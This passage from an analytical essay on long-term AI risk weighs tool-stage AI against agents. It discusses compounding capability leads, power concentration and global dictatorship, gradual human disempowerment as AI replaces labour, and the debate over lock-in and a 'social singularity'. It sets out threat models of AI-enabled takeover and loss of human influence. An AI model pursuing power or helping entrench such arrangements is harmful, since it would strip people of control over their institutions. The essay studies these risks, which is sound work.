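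Agents also make it easier to concentrate power, because someone who seizes a country using supervised tools still needs thousands of people to cooperate. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose two countries follow the same path three months apart, and their capability first doubles in 12 months, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. After a year, the leader is 19% ahead. After 21 months it is twice as capable as its rival, and just under ten weeks later it is nearly five times as capable. If every doubling took 12 months, the lead would stay at 19%.

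A tool stage might reduce this danger by giving everyone time to strengthen their defences. But it might also increase the danger, because the first country to deploy agents would benefit most from any planning overhang. MacAskill thinks a global dictatorship would probably be especially bad, because the people most likely to run one are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic.

The design of new beings is most directly connected to present models. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early technical and policy choices that leave lasting traces in later models. For example, an agent trained on records of supervised work might inherit a habit of asking for approval before acting. For now, developers can train that habit out of the next model if customers dislike it. It would last for centuries only if developers stopped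 wanting to change it or lost the ability to.

### Losing influence without a decision

Most of the dangers in the table involve somebody who wants to keep control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence even if nobody wanted that. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that this could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from seeking power.

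People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a government treats these people badly enough, they may strike, emigrate or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to weaken as AI replaces human work. Losing influence in one area can also cause people to lose it in another. For example, a company that needs few workers can still lobby for laws that could make it easier to replace the rest.

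A series of reversible steps can produce an outcome that can't be reversed. Suppose a government has ten departments and hands the work of one more to agents each year. Each department can switch back to human staff within two years, while the people who used to do the work are still available. Officials can undo each decision at the time they make it, but soon after the tenth, only the two departments that switched most recently can still go back.

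People's power to demand a reversal may shrink over the same period. Suppose taxes on work supply 60% of the government's revenue at the beginning and 20% ten years later. A general strike would then threaten a fifth of the government's revenue instead of most of it. Voters who wanted to restore all ten departments at once would be demanding a much larger and more expensive change than any single step the government had taken, and they would have less bargaining power.

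Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because governments give them a good deal of attention even though few do paid work. But pensioners vote, and the officials and police who serve them are still people. Countries that live on oil revenue are closer to the world Kulveit and colleagues describe. Many are autocracies, but Norway is a secure democracy. Norway had democratic institutions long before it found oil, so the order of events may have mattered a lot. If the same is true of AI, people would be wise to secure their political rights before governments stop needing their work.

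### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios of this kind are too technologically deterministic because they include feedback that worsens the danger, neglect feedback that would slow or reverse it, and treat people as onlookers.

The first of the missing social mechanisms is that people respond to what they think AI means for them, and those who share a view can organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later destroyed threshing machines. Jedlička imagines future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

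Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would spread uniformly around the world, because countries would respond differently. The European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security might help it absorb job losses, while China's Communist Party could control deployment directly.

Society could change abruptly before the technology does. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that people cause because they expect an AI breakthrough. People who act on a prediction that AI will take over could then prevent the takeover, much as people who act on a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

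Jedlička is right that a forecast without resistance is incomplete, but the examples of resistance are only partly reassuring. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Hollywood writers won limits on AI by striking in 2023, but they could do that because the studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of bargaining power. Conflict is therefore more likely to reopen a settled arrangement while human work is still valuable. Later, AI could also help security forces contain a revolt.

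Differences between countries are a stronger reason to doubt that the effects would last. If one country kept people in its courts and ministries and did well, others could copy it. Copying it would be much harder if the countries that handed over the most work to AI also became the richest and best armed.

Jedlička doesn't claim to have a predictive model, and allows that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it.

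### Where the evidence runs out

There is good historical evidence that early designs can last for decades, and mixed evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI. The next step in the argument is that institutions respond less to people once they need less human work. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure human influence but don't measure it. Researchers could start by testing whether governments that get less of their revenue from taxes on work respond less to public opinion, though countries also differ in many other ways.

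Only arguments support the claim that powerful AI could lead to lock-in, where institutions last indefinitely. Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of that case and the main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

An effect that depends on several uncertain steps can still matter if enough is at stake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that the tool stage shapes later agents, a 30% chance that those agents then affect who holds power, and a 10% chance that the resulting arrangement lasts for centuries. The chance of all three is 2.4%, which is a lot for something that could affect every later generation. But that 2.4% includes cases where starting with tools makes the lasting arrangement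 worse, so it isn't by itself a reason to start with them.

Thorstad accepts that some choices may avoid this problem. American surveys found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across for $70 million. If human extinction would be bad, detecting such an asteroid is clearly beneficial. Nobody can yet say whether a tool stage would make the distant future better or worse. Its effects over the next few decades are much easier to judge, because people can observe the first of them and still respond.
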